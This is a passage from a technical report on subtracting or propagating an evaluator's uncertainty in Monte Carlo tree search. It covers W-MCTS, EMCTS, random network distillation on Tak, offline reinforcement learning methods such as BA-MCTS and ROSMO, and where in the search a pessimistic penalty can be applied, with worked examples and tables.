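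To combine the distributions of several moves, the backup looks for the one distribution that is closest to all of them on average, weighting each move by its visits. The measure of closeness is a form of Wasserstein distance, which treats the difference between two distributions as the cost of moving probability from one to the other. With the version that Dam and colleagues chose, the node's mean is the same power mean as in Power-UCT, and its standard deviation follows the same formula:

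standard deviation of node = ( Σ (N(a)/N) · sd(a)^p )^(1/p)

Suppose a node has 80 visits to a move with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.03, and 20 visits to a move with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.06. With p = 1, W-MCTS gives the node a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.036. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, they would partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the weighted average would be 0.027. W-MCTS in effect allows for no cancellation, which is a sensible precaution when one network has scored both moves.

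A large p gives the node a distribution that doesn't describe either move. With p = 100, the node's mean is about 0.60, which is the mean of the better move, but its standard deviation is about 0.06, which comes from the worse one.

The standard deviations in W-MCTS measure sampling error, so they approach zero as the search continues, leaving a single value at each node. Distributional search instead stores the spread of the returns themselves. After a million visits to a bet on a fair coin, it still stores the full spread of outcomes, while W-MCTS stores a value of half the prize with a standard deviation near zero.

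W-MCTS uses its standard deviations to explore. One version adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each move's mean and picks the move with the highest total. The other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from each move's distribution and picks the move with the highest draw, so it sometimes selects an uncertain move. Neither version subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. A designer could easily back up the mean minus k standard deviations, but Dam and colleagues did not test that.

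Their tests do suggest that the stored uncertainty is useful for exploration. In PocMan, they compared average rewards over 1,000 runs:

| Method | 1,024 simulations | 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| UCT | 23.4 | 28.5 |
| W-MCTS, optimistic selection, p = 1 | 50.9 | 54.6 |
| W-MCTS, Thompson sampling, p = 100 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| D2NG | 71.6 | 72.2 |

D2NG, an older method, also uses Thompson sampling but doesn't pass uncertainty up the tree in this way. It did better than W-MCTS with the smaller budget and worse with the larger one, so Thompson sampling may account for much of the improvement over UCT. The two W-MCTS versions differ in p as well as in whether they use Thompson sampling, so it is hard to attribute differences in their results to either change alone. On Taxi, a grid where an agent must collect three passengers before reaching its destination, only the Thompson sampling version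 picked up all three.

Dam and colleagues also prove that the Thompson version's chance of choosing the wrong move at the root goes to zero as simulations increase. The proof assumes that each move's average converges to its correct value, so it doesn't cover an evaluator whose error persists throughout a branch.

### How much of a subtree is unexplored

A visit count also doesn't measure the size of the subtree below a move. Ten visits settle the value of a move that ends the game but reveal very little about one with a million continuations. *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) tracks how much of a subtree remains unexplored with a number that starts at 1 and reaches 0 once the search has seen every line in it. A new leaf gets 0 if the game ends there and 1 otherwise. Each node gets the average of its children's numbers, weighted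 by visits, with an untried move counted as one visit to a child at 1. For example, a node with two visits to a child at 1/2 and one visit to a child at 0 gets (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 0)/3 = 1/3.

The search multiplies a move's exploration bonus by this number, so it stops visiting subtrees that it has nearly exhausted. In a chain of states where one action moves forward, the other ends the episode and only the last state gives a reward, ordinary MCTS learned nothing at lengths of 25 or more, while the modified search learned at lengths up to 100. Moerland and colleagues weight the backup by the visits that standard MCTS would have made, to keep the extra exploration from affecting the values. Otherwise, heavy exploration of a poor subtree would lower the value of the node above it.

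This number provides some information that the other methods lack, because it falls when the search reaches real endings, where it no longer depends on the evaluator. But it doesn't measure how reliable the evaluator is in the unexplored part of the tree. In a chess middlegame, hardly any line reaches the end of the game, so the number would stay close to 1 for almost every move, and a penalty based on it would lower all their values by about the same amount.

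### Ten thousand visits to an overrated move

None of these statistics would rescue the program from move B in the earlier example, which is worth 0.30 but keeps scoring about 0.70 however deep the search goes. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error after 10,000 visits is 0.3/√10,000 = 0.003:

| Visits to B | Standard error | Lower bound, k = 2 | Lower bound, k = 5 |
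|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With ten visits and k = 5, the lower bound is below the true value. By 10,000 visits it has risen to 0.69, which is above the true value, now 133 standard errors below the average. The bound is correct for the evaluator's average score, but it would apply to the position's true value only if the evaluator were unbiased.

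The bound can even make the mistake worse. In the earlier example, PUCT gave B about 700 visits and A about 100, so B gets the smaller penalty. With k = 5 and a spread of 0.3 for both moves, B's bound is 0.64 and A's is 0.40. The bound therefore widens B's lead from 0.15 to 0.24, although A is the better move.

A larger k doesn't solve the problem for long. Even if A received no penalty, bringing B down to 0.55 would take k = 5 after 100 visits, about 16 after 1,000 and 50 after 10,000. With k that large, the search would reject nearly every move with fewer visits than its rivals.

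The formula s/√N also understates the standard error when scores share an error. If the evaluator's errors within a branch were correlated at only 0.1, the standard error of the average would level off at about 0.095 (0.3 × √0.1) instead of falling to zero. The search can't estimate that correlation from the scores in the branch, because an error that raises all of them by 0.40 leaves the differences between them unchanged, and s measures only those differences. An evaluator that is consistently wrong therefore gets a narrower interval than one whose errors are scattered around the right answer. To lower B's value after thousands of visits, the search needs an estimate of the evaluator's epistemic uncertainty that does not shrink just because the visit count grows.

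## Subtracting the evaluator's own uncertainty

Oren and colleagues' Epistemic Monte Carlo tree search (EMCTS) stores an estimate of the evaluator's uncertainty alongside the value of every move. Each new position gets a value and an uncertainty estimate, and the search carries both up the tree.

### From a new leaf to the root

The uncertainty takes the form of a variance. It represents the spread among the values that different evaluators could give while fitting the same training data equally well. EMCTS adds four operations to the ordinary search loop:

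1. At a new leaf, the program records the evaluator's value and the estimated variance of that value. If it has also learned the game's rewards from experience, it records a variance for the reward on the last move.
2. On the way back up, it computes the variance of the return from each position on the path: variance of the return = variance of the reward + γ² × variance of the return from the next position. As before, γ is the discount factor.
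3. For each move, it takes the square root of these variances and averages the results over all n visits: σ(a) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the return on visit i.
4. When it selects a move, it uses Q(a) + βσ(a) in place of Q(a) and keeps the usual exploration bonus.

In chess or Go, the rewards are known exactly and arrive only at the end of the game, so without discounting (γ = 1) a leaf's standard deviation reaches the root unchanged.

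With learned rewards, the uncertainties add up along the path. Suppose γ is 0.9, the leaf's value has a standard deviation of 0.20, and each of the two moves above it has a reward with a standard deviation of 0.10. The variance is 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.04 = 0.0424 after one step and 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.0424 = 0.0443 after two, which gives a standard deviation of 0.21. This calculation treats the errors along the path as independent. Oren and colleagues point out that neural networks may violate that assumption, and offer a more cautious version that adds the discounted standard deviations instead, which here gives 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.162 = 0.35.

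### Why the search averages standard deviations

The quantity averaged in step 3 determines whether the uncertainty persists through a long search. If the errors at different leaves were independent, the standard deviation of the average would shrink as 1/√n. A single network scores every leaf, so Oren and colleagues do not assume independence. Because the covariance of two quantities can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, the standard deviation of an average is never larger than the average of the standard deviations. EMCTS uses this upper bound.

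The difference is large. For 400 leaves, each with an uncertainty of 0.2, the uncertainty of the average depends on how strongly the errors are correlated:

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 0.20 |

EMCTS always uses the value for fully shared errors. In the earlier example, move B scores 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.20, and move A scores 0.55 with an uncertainty of 0.05. If every leaf below a move has that move's uncertainty, the average uncertainties stay at 0.20 and 0.05 after any number of visits, and the search prefers A once the penalty multiplier exceeds 1. If the program assumed independent errors instead, 700 visits to B and 100 to A would reduce the uncertainties to about 0.008 and 0.005, and the multiplier would have to be nearly 59 before the search preferred A.

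The averaged uncertainty can still fall when the search reaches positions whose values are less uncertain. If 200 of the 400 visits reach the end of the game, where the result is certain, the average drops to 0.10.

This caution overstates the uncertainty wherever errors do cancel. A move that leads to 400 unrelated positions gets the same σ as one that leads to 400 near-copies of a single position, although the network's errors are more likely to cancel across unrelated positions.

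### Setting β below zero

With β = −1.5, most visits in the same example go to A, so a program that plays the most-visited move plays A. Oren and colleagues proposed this setting mainly for training. A program that learns from old or fixed data could compute its training values with the pessimistic search to avoid learning overestimates.

Their guarantee covers only the optimistic direction. They prove that, if the reward estimates are right on average, the true value of the best policy lies below the maximum over policies of estimated value plus 1/√δ standard deviations, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, that means adding about 4.5 standard deviations. Subtracting that many instead would lower B by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a usable negative β would have to come from tuning.

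Reversing the sign also invalidates the proof, which uses an inequality that holds for a policy fixed in advance. The optimal policy meets this condition because it does not depend on the estimates. A pessimistic search chooses its plan by comparing estimates, which introduces maximisation bias, so the plan's true value may fall below its lower bound more often than δ implies.

### What the exploration experiments tested

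Oren and colleagues tested EMCTS on two kinds of problem in which an agent almost never earns a reward by chance. In one, the agent wrote programs in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump elsewhere in the program. It wrote one number at a time and earned a reward only if the finished program passed every test. The harder task was to output the input unchanged. The shortest known solution has six numbers, each with 16 possible values, so there are more than 16 million combinations. Over 15 training runs, AlphaZero with EMCTS needed far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero.

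The other problem was Deep Sea, a grid in which an agent moves down one row at a time and finds the reward only if it goes right at every step. On a 40 × 40 grid, the agents compared as follows:

| Agent | Runs that found the goal | Average steps, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 0 of 20 | – |
| AlphaZero, uncertainty added only after the search | 91% of 35 | 22,801 |
| AlphaZero with EMCTS | 94% of 35 | 10,539 |
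| MuZero | 0 of 20 | – |
| MuZero, uncertainty added only after the search | 57% of 21 | 29,945 |
| MuZero with EMCTS | 100% of 23 | 14,339 |

Carrying uncertainty through the tree roughly halved the time to the goal compared with adding it at the end. However, the MuZero agents used a perfect copy of the environment and an exact count of earlier visits to estimate how familiar a step was. Their results show how well the search uses a reliable estimate, which a program in a large game would not have.

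Success at exploration is also a weaker test of the uncertainty estimate than pessimism would be. An exploring agent corrects an undeserved bonus as it learns, but an undeserved penalty can persist. Exploration needs only a rough indication of which states are new, while a penalty has to be about as large as the error it is meant to offset. Neither experiment measured whether σ was largest where values were most inflated, and Oren and colleagues switched the uncertainty term off when they evaluated their trained agents.

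A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of EMCTS with a negative β, though one may exist. A survey passage in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes EMCTS as an aid to exploration. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) estimates uncertainty in a language-model search and adds it as a bonus.

### Sources of the uncertainty estimate

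EMCTS doesn't produce the variance at a leaf. A separate estimator has to supply it, and the common choices measure rather different things.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, and the uncertainty is the spread of their scores. If five networks score a position at 0.70, 0.72, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69, the standard deviation is about 0.02. If they score it at 0.90, 0.40, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.85, the mean is still 0.70 but the standard deviation is 0.20. The spread is convenient to subtract because it is in the same units as the value. It fails as a measure of uncertainty when the networks all make the same mistake, because their scores then agree.

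Visit counts measure familiarity by recording how often the agent met a position during training. Unlike the counts inside a search tree, they don't change when the agent searches longer. For the MuZero agents in Deep Sea, Oren and colleagues set the uncertainty of a step to roughly 1/C, where C is the number of times the agent had taken that step before. Large games have too many positions to count individually, so agents convert each position into a short code, called a hash, and record the codes. The designer chooses what the hash ignores. In the SUBLEQ experiment, hashing only the program's input and output led to a solution much sooner than hashing the complete state, because it treated programs with the same effect as equally familiar.

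Random network distillation (RND) estimates uncertainty without counting. On every position the program meets, it trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose random weights never change. The trained network should copy well on familiar positions and make larger errors on new ones, so the size of the error serves as the uncertainty. The error isn't in units of winning probability or reward, so someone has to choose a scale. Oren and colleagues multiplied it by 1.0 in one Deep Sea setup and by 0.001 in another.

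Counts and RND describe only the current step. A position can be thoroughly familiar and still lead to moves the program has never tried, in which case its value is uncertain too. The uncertainty Bellman equation covers this by adding up uncertainty over future steps:

u(s, a) = η(s, a) + γ² × average of u over the next moves

Here η is the uncertainty of the current step, from counts or RND, and a network learns to predict the total u. That network can be wrong about new positions, so EMCTS uses the larger of the predicted total and η/(1 − γ²), which is what the total would be if every later step were as uncertain as this one. With the Deep Sea setting of γ = 0.995, η/(1 − γ²) is about 100η.

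### Random network distillation on the game of Tak

In the bachelor's thesis *Exploration When Everything Looks New*, Vadocz (2024) tried to use EMCTS on Tak, a two-player board game without chance. Inexperience with the method is unlikely to explain what went wrong, since Vadocz co-authored the EMCTS paper with Oren, who supervised the thesis with Spaan.

RND failed to separate positions the program had trained on from new ones. Its error fell at about the same pace for both during training, and the remaining gap was smaller than differences unrelated to familiarity. Positions with larger numerical inputs produced larger errors whether or not the network had seen them. Vadocz rescaled the inputs and outputs, changed the two networks' architecture, multiplied their weights by constants and varied how often each position appeared in training. None of this worked reliably, and he gave up on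 RND. A pessimistic search using these estimates would have penalised positions largely for the size of their inputs.

Vadocz turned to two kinds of hash. One, which he called LCGHash, gives even similar positions different codes and so recognises almost nothing but exact repeats. The other, SimHash, tends to give similar positions the same code. He checked both on positions that he had deliberately kept out of the training data:

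- LCGHash correctly reported nearly all of them as new. But along random games almost every position was new after a few moves, so it could not tell one direction from another.
- SimHash soon reported most of the early positions as already seen, although the network had never trained on them. It still reported many late positions as new.

Neither hash improved playing strength when it guided exploration. Agents visited more distinct positions, but their Elo ratings stayed close to those of an agent without the method. One LCGHash agent with a larger β may have been slightly weaker. Each version had only one to three training runs, too few to detect a small effect.

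Vadocz tested only positive β. With a negative β, LCGHash would give nearly every line more than a few moves deep the same penalty, so the ranking of moves would hardly change. SimHash would give some positions outside the training data no penalty at all. That would be harmless if the network evaluated those positions as accurately as the ones they resemble, but the hash was not designed to match how the network generalises. Vadocz suggested an ensemble of value networks as a more promising source of uncertainty estimates, since disagreement among good players is a sign that a position is unclear.

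### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Offline reinforcement learning is the field in which researchers have tested pessimism most. An offline program learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't collect more. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why optimism fails there: the program would favour actions about which the data contain little information, and it would never get the chance to find out that they were bad. Pessimistic value iteration, a method by Jin, Yang and Wang, therefore subtracts a penalty at every backup:

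Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ grows with the uncertainty about that state and action. A game program choosing a move is in a similar position, because its evaluator will get no more training before the program has to play.

The main theoretical benefit is that the data only have to cover good behaviour well, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains. Suppose the best action has an interval of 0.55 to 0.65, and every action's interval contains its true value. The program picks the action with the highest lower bound, which must be at least 0.55, so the chosen action is worth at least 0.55 and the loss is at most 0.10. This holds even if the data contain almost nothing about the other actions. A program that picked the highest estimate could lose far more, because it might choose a badly covered action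 whose estimate was too high by chance.

Pessimism is not always the best rule. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that in simple bandit problems with fixed data, greedy, optimistic and pessimistic choices all have the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to constant factors. Pessimism does better when the recorded behaviour often included good actions. If it rarely did, the good actions are the uncertain ones, and optimism can do better.

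### Penalising rewards inside the tree

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a tree search, BA-MCTS, that does subtract uncertainty. It first trains an ensemble of 6 to 13 models on the recorded data, each of which predicts the next state and the reward. The search starts by weighting all models equally, then along each line gives more weight to the models that best explain the steps so far.

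This adjustment can't help where every model is poor, so the search also lowers the reward on each step:

penalised reward = reward − λ × standard deviation of the models' predictions

Each prediction here is a model's reward plus the discounted value of its predicted next state. If the predictions for a step have a standard deviation of 2 and λ is 0.5, the search deducts 1 from that step's reward. The backup sums the discounted penalised rewards, so with a discount factor of 0.99, five such steps in a row lower the value of the line by about 4.9.

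The penalty reflects disagreement among the models about the next state, but not errors in the value network, because the same network scores every model's prediction. If the models agree on a state that the network overrates, the standard deviation is zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that the estimated value at the root approaches the best achievable value in the penalised model, apart from an error due to the value network at the leaves. The gap between the best achievable values in the penalised model and the real environment depends on the penalty.

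BA-MCTS averaged 80.3 over three training runs on 12 simulated robot tasks from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark that scores random behaviour as 0 and an expert as 100. MOBILE, the strongest other method, averaged 76.5. The tasks combine three robots with four datasets of different quality. But the search ran only during training, where it helped to produce a policy network. That network controlled the robot by itself in the tests, so the scores don't directly measure how well a pessimistic search chooses actions.

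To isolate the contributions, Chen and colleagues rebuilt their program on the code of an older method and removed the penalty by setting λ to 0. These versions used the older method's penalty, which is also based on disagreement within the ensemble:

| Version | Average with penalty | Average without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No tree search | 71.1 | 55.4 |
| Tree search | 74.5 | 60.6 |
| Tree search, network trained to copy its choices | 74.6 | 68.0 |

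The penalty added about 14 points with tree search and 16 without it, while search added 3 to 5. Search therefore helped on average even without the penalty, so in these tasks it did not simply make the model's errors worse. These results don't show how much of the penalty's benefit came from using it in the tree, because setting λ to 0 also removed it from the rewards that trained the policy network. An experiment that removed the penalty only from the tree, as Chang and colleagues did for robot control, would separate the two effects.

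The averages hide large differences between tasks. Removing the penalty from the tree-search version cut the score from 76 to 27 for the HalfCheetah robot with a mixture of medium and expert data, but raised it from 97 to 104 for the Hopper robot with medium data. Removing it improved the score in 4 of the 12 tasks, two of them only slightly. The best λ evidently depends on the task, and the values in these experiments ranged from 0.5 to 100. Chen and colleagues took most of them from the older method, whose developers had tuned it on this benchmark. A designer with only recorded data would have no environment for that tuning.

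BA-MCTS also did well at controlling a simulated tokamak, a device that confines plasma for nuclear fusion. Its average score over three tasks was −20.6, where 0 is perfect, compared with −28.0 for the version without tree search and −60.5 for a widely used offline method that doesn't learn a model. Chen and colleagues didn't test a version without the penalty on these tasks, so the result supports the whole design rather than pessimism in particular.

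### Staying close to the data instead

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, dealt with unreliable predictions by searching less. They started from MuZero Unplugged, a version of MuZero that learns from recorded data, and suspected that its tree search often leaves the region the data cover. A learned model makes errors there, and these compound with each further step.

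Their alternative, ROSMO, uses the model to look one step ahead. For each action it computes the advantage, which is how much the predicted reward and next value together exceed the current state's value. It then multiplies the action's current probability by e raised to the advantage, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two equally likely actions with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 get new probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the network trains towards them.

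ROSMO guards against unfamiliar actions by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the network for imitating recorded actions with a positive advantage. It subtracts nothing from its value estimates and needs no measure of uncertainty. The added term gives no support to actions that never appear in the data, whether they are good or bad.

On 12 Atari games, ROSMO averaged 194% of the level of the agent that had collected the data, compared with 151% for MuZero Unplugged. Both averages include only the middle half of the scores. ROSMO reached the 150% mark in 1 hour, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours. Liu and colleagues used scaled-down versions of both programs to save computing time, so a full-sized MuZero Unplugged might compare better.

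Smaller experiments support their explanation. In a game of catching a falling ball, both programs scored almost perfectly on data from an agent that never acted at random. When the data came from an agent whose actions were random half the time, MuZero Unplugged fell to 0.40 and ROSMO to 0.92. MuZero Unplugged also did badly with many simulations and a deep search, and limiting the depth recovered much of the loss. Hallak and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Atari, where one-step search hurt performance most. Their search used an exact copy of the game, so each additional step added correct rewards, whereas MuZero Unplugged predicts its rewards with the model.

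The ablation on Ms. Pac-Man compared the full program with its two parts. Imitation alone learned quickly and then levelled off. One-step lookahead alone later overtook it, and the combination did best. Lookahead without imitation worked least well when data were scarce, which is when predictions for unrecorded actions have the least support. Because ROSMO changes both the search depth and the training loss, we can't tell from its lead over MuZero Unplugged whether a penalty for uncertainty would have fixed the deeper search.

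## Where in the search the penalty is applied

A program with an estimate of its evaluator's uncertainty can subtract it at four points in the search:

- Leaf score: the program lowers each new evaluation before adding it to the tree.
- Backup: every node lowers the value it passes to its parent.
- Selection: the tree stores plain averages, and the program subtracts the penalty only while deciding where the next visit goes.
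- Final choice: the search runs as usual, and the program penalises the moves at the root once, at the end.

Few experiments compare these options, so most of the comparison below is arithmetic on numbers made up for this report.

### Penalised leaves and penalised averages

Lowering the leaf scores looks cruder than EMCTS, which keeps an average uncertainty next to every average score. But in a game where the only reward is the final result, and without discounting, the two give the same values. Suppose n visits below a move returned scores v₁ to vₙ with uncertainties s₁ to sₙ. The average of the lowered scores is

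[(v₁ − k·s₁) + … + (vₙ − k·sₙ)] / n = Q − kσ

where Q is the average score and σ the average uncertainty. Take two leaves, one scored 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.3 and the other 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1. With k = 1, the lowered scores are 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.50. The plain scores average 0.70 and the uncertainties 0.20, and the difference is again 0.50.

This holds only for the same set of visits. A search that lowers its leaf scores and then selects in the ordinary way makes the same visits as EMCTS with β = −k, since both compare moves by Q − kσ. A search that selects by Q alone visits other positions and gets other averages. The choice of visits can have a large effect on the averages. KataGo's release notes for version 1.9.0 describe a problem where surplus search threads had to examine poor moves because other threads were already searching the good ones. The poor scores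 lowered the averages enough for KataGo to miss tactics.

The equality fails when rewards along the way are uncertain. In the earlier example with two uncertain rewards above an uncertain leaf, EMCTS combined the three into a standard deviation of 0.21, so lowering the combined value takes off 0.21k. Lowering each reward and the leaf separately takes off 0.35k, the same as the more cautious version of EMCTS. The equality also fails with a maximum backup. If a node offers the earlier moves A (0.55, uncertainty 0.05) and B (0.70, uncertainty 0.20) and k is 1.5, lowering the scores before taking the maximum gives A's 0.475, while taking the maximum first picks B and then lowers its score to 0.40.

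The practical drawback of lowering the leaf values is that the search keeps only one number, so the program can't try a different k afterwards or recover the plain average. A contributor to the forum thread *On the accuracy of winrates* similarly says that in Go programs, the search absorbs the error term into its estimate whether the program adjusts a visit's value or its weight, and that judging that estimate's accuracy takes further information.

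### Subtracting the same doubt at every level

A penalty in the backup is easy to get wrong. Suppose each node subtracts k times its uncertainty, passes the lowered value and the same uncertainty to its parent, and the parent subtracts again. A single doubtful leaf then costs the line one penalty per level. For a one-player problem with k = 1:

| Line | Leaf score | Uncertainty | Levels | Subtracted once | Subtracted at every level |
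|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.70 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Short | 0.55 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The long line loses the comparison even though it has the higher score and the lower uncertainty. MCTS searches deepest along the highest-rated moves, so this mistake harms those moves most.

The same mistake has a different result in a two-player program that converts the score to the other player's perspective at each level. Subtracting 0.05 from a score of 0.70 leaves 0.65, which is 0.35 for the other player. Subtracting 0.05 again gives 0.30, the score the other player would have had with no penalty. The penalties cancel in pairs, so whether the search is pessimistic depends on whether the leaf is an odd or even number of levels down.

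Pessimistic value iteration, an offline method, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) at every backup without counting the same error twice, because each penalty covers only the error that one step introduces. Penalties based on visit counts must also avoid double counting, because a parent's visits include all of its children's visits.

### How pessimistic selection starves a move

Putting the penalty in the selection rule saves visits when the extra visits would teach the search nothing. It costs a good move when they would have settled the doubt. How many visits the uncertain move still gets depends heavily on its prior. With A and B as before, k = 1.5, MuZero's constants and 800 simulations, B gets roughly:

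| Prior for B | Visits, selecting by the average | Visits, selecting by the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 700 | 175 |
| 5% | 575 | 15 |

Suppose that B is worth 0.70 this time, and that its first 50 visits land in unfamiliar positions while later ones reach positions the network knows well, where the uncertainty is 0.05. After 575 visits, B's average uncertainty has fallen to 0.063 and its lower bound has risen to 0.61, well above A's 0.475, so the program plays B. With equal priors, even the pessimistic search gets past the fiftieth visit and reaches these familiar positions. With a 5% prior, B gets only about 15 visits and the search plays A, which is 0.15 worse. It would need around 4,400 simulations to give B its fiftieth visit.

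One safeguard is to guarantee every candidate move some visits before penalties take effect. Sequential Halving, which Vadocz used at the root in his Tak experiments, visits all candidates equally often, drops the worse half, and repeats. With four candidates and 800 simulations, each gets 100 visits before the program drops any. This protects only the root moves that the program picked as candidates.

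The prior can also work against the penalty. Oren and colleagues trained a separate prior for exploration, because a prior learned from ordinary play may lead the search away from the uncertain moves it should examine. A pessimistic search has the opposite problem if its prior comes from searches that selected by the plain average, because that prior will keep leading it toward the moves those searches overrated.

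### Searching by the average and choosing by the bound

A program that stores the average and the uncertainty separately can use one rule to direct the search and another to pick the move. Kaufmann and Koolen include both rules in their definition of the problem, with a sampling rule that chooses the next leaf and a recommendation rule that picks the best move at the end. Oren and colleagues' suggestions for pessimism include applying it after the search, by subtracting the uncertainty from the search's value when computing a training target, and during the search, by using a negative β throughout.

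Parallel search already uses a penalty, called virtual loss, that is not part of the final values. *Utilizing Variance and Uncertainty in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Růžička, 2023) describes how it works. When one thread picks a position, the program temporarily records a loss there so that other threads look elsewhere, and it removes the loss when the real score arrives.

Searching by the average and choosing by the bound works well for moves A and B. B gets 700 of the 800 visits, but its average uncertainty stays at 0.20 because none of those visits reaches a familiar position. The final bounds are 0.475 for A and 0.40 for B. The program must then play the move with the higher bound, because if it plays the most-visited move, as Lc0 does, it will play B.

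Applying the penalty only at the root can fail when the uncertain option is deeper in the tree. Suppose a move M leads to a position where the program will choose between A and B. If the search selects by average value, seven-eighths of the visits below M go to B, and M gets an average score of 0.68 and an average uncertainty of 0.18, for a lower bound of 0.41. But a program that chooses by the lower bound would play A, whose bound is 0.475. If another root move has a value of 0.45 with no uncertainty, the program plays that move and rejects M, the better option, because of B, which it would never have played. Selecting by the lower bound inside the tree mostly fixes this, since it raises M's bound to 0.46. A program could also search by the average and then work back up the tree, replacing the average and uncertainty at each of its own nodes with those of the child with the highest lower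 bound. This would give M a bound of 0.475, provided A had enough visits for its average and uncertainty to be reliable.

The Deep Sea experiment is the only measured comparison of these placements. Using uncertainty during the search worked better there, but the experiment tested only optimism. The result may not hold for pessimism, because an optimistic bonus attracts the visits that correct it.

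The notes for a later KataGo release, *New Neural Net Architecture!*, report a mild improvement in strength at low visit counts after the developers smoothed its lower-bound rule for choosing the final move and extended the rule to moves with fewer visits.

### The opponent's replies

In a two-player game, the search needs a rule for whose pessimism applies on the opponent's turn. Suppose the opponent has two replies. R1 is worth 0.60 to the searching player, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and R2 is worth 0.58, with an uncertainty of 0.25. With k = 1, the searching player's lower bounds are 0.58 and 0.33. The opponent picks the reply with the smaller bound, so the position is worth 0.33. Kaufmann and Koolen's rule of passing the smallest lower bound up the tree gives the same value.

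The program can instead model an opponent who is pessimistic about its own prospects. From the opponent's side, R1 is worth 0.40 and R2 is worth 0.42, and the penalties reduce these values to 0.38 and 0.17. This opponent avoids R2 because the position is unclear. The backup therefore uses R1 and gives the position a value of 0.58, which R2 no longer affects even though it might lose the game.

A third possibility is an opponent who simply picks the better average, with the program applying its own penalty afterwards. In this example it gives 0.33 as well, but only because R2's average is slightly better for the opponent. If R2 were worth 0.62 to the searching player, the three models would give:

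| How the modelled opponent chooses | R2 worth 0.58 | R2 worth 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| By the searching player's lower bound | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| By the plain average | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| By its own lower bound | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In Tak, Vadocz's agent explored on its own moves but used plain selection for the opponent's. Adding the exploration term at every node would have assumed that the opponent also wanted to explore, when it should be expected to play to win. The same reasoning rules out modeling the opponent as cautious, because a real opponent has no reason to avoid R2 just because the program is uncertain about it. But the table also shows a weakness of using plain averages for the opponent's choice, since a change of 0.04 in one uncertain score moves the result by 0.25.

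Programs can easily make the opponent cautious by accident. Many store each value from the perspective of the player to move and use one selection formula at every node, so a negative β makes both sides cautious. To stay pessimistic from the searching player's perspective, a program has to flip the sign of β on the opponent's turns. The opponent then adds the uncertainty to its own value estimates, getting 0.42 for R1 and 0.67 for R2, and chooses R2.

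Lowered leaf scores need the same correction. Suppose the opponent is to move at a leaf, and the evaluator gives the opponent a winning probability of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.20. If the program subtracts the uncertainty without checking whose turn it is, the opponent's probability becomes 0.10 and the searching player's becomes 0.90 instead of 0.50. This error raises the searching player's score most at the leaves where the uncertainty is largest.

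KataGo has an option with a similar interaction, though it concerns move patterns, not uncertainty. Users can attach a bonus or a penalty to a sequence of moves. The program's developer, lightvector, explains in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* that the search treats the players as adversaries, so if one strongly prefers a move, the other tries to avoid situations that allow it. One user wanted to analyse a game in which he, as Black, would never make a certain invasion, but found that the analysis assumed White wouldn't either.

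Pessimism on the searching player's side makes an uncertain reply such as R2 look attractive to the modelled opponent, so the search visits it often. With equal priors, R2 gets about 735 of 800 visits, and the average lower bound at the node is 0.35. If those visits reach familiar positions and R2's uncertainty falls to 0.05, its lower bound rises to 0.53. Uncertain moves therefore get too few visits mainly at the program's own turns.

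If the opponent knows no more than the evaluator, and the evaluator's errors average out to zero, the position is worth 0.58. If the opponent can see the true values and R2's error is normally distributed, the opponent will choose R2 only when it is worse for the searching player than R1. The position is then worth 0.49 on average, which corresponds to k of about 0.36. Penalizing the opponent's replies therefore makes sense even when the only goal is to win as often as possible, but k = 1, which gives 0.33, is too large here. A larger k would be justified if there were more uncertain replies, because a well-informed opponent would gain more from choosing among them.

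### Giving uncertain scores less weight

KataGo's way of using the network's uncertainty is to let uncertain evaluations count for less in the average. This differs from subtracting a penalty, as the two leaves from the start of the section show. With weights of one divided by the uncertainty, the 0.9 gets a weight of 3.3 and the 0.5 a weight of 10, so the weighted average is 0.60. The table compares this with two other cases:

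| Two leaves, with uncertainties | Plain average | Inverse-uncertainty weights | Penalty, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (0.3) and 0.5 (0.1) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 (0.1) and 0.5 (0.3) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (0.2) and 0.7 (0.2) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

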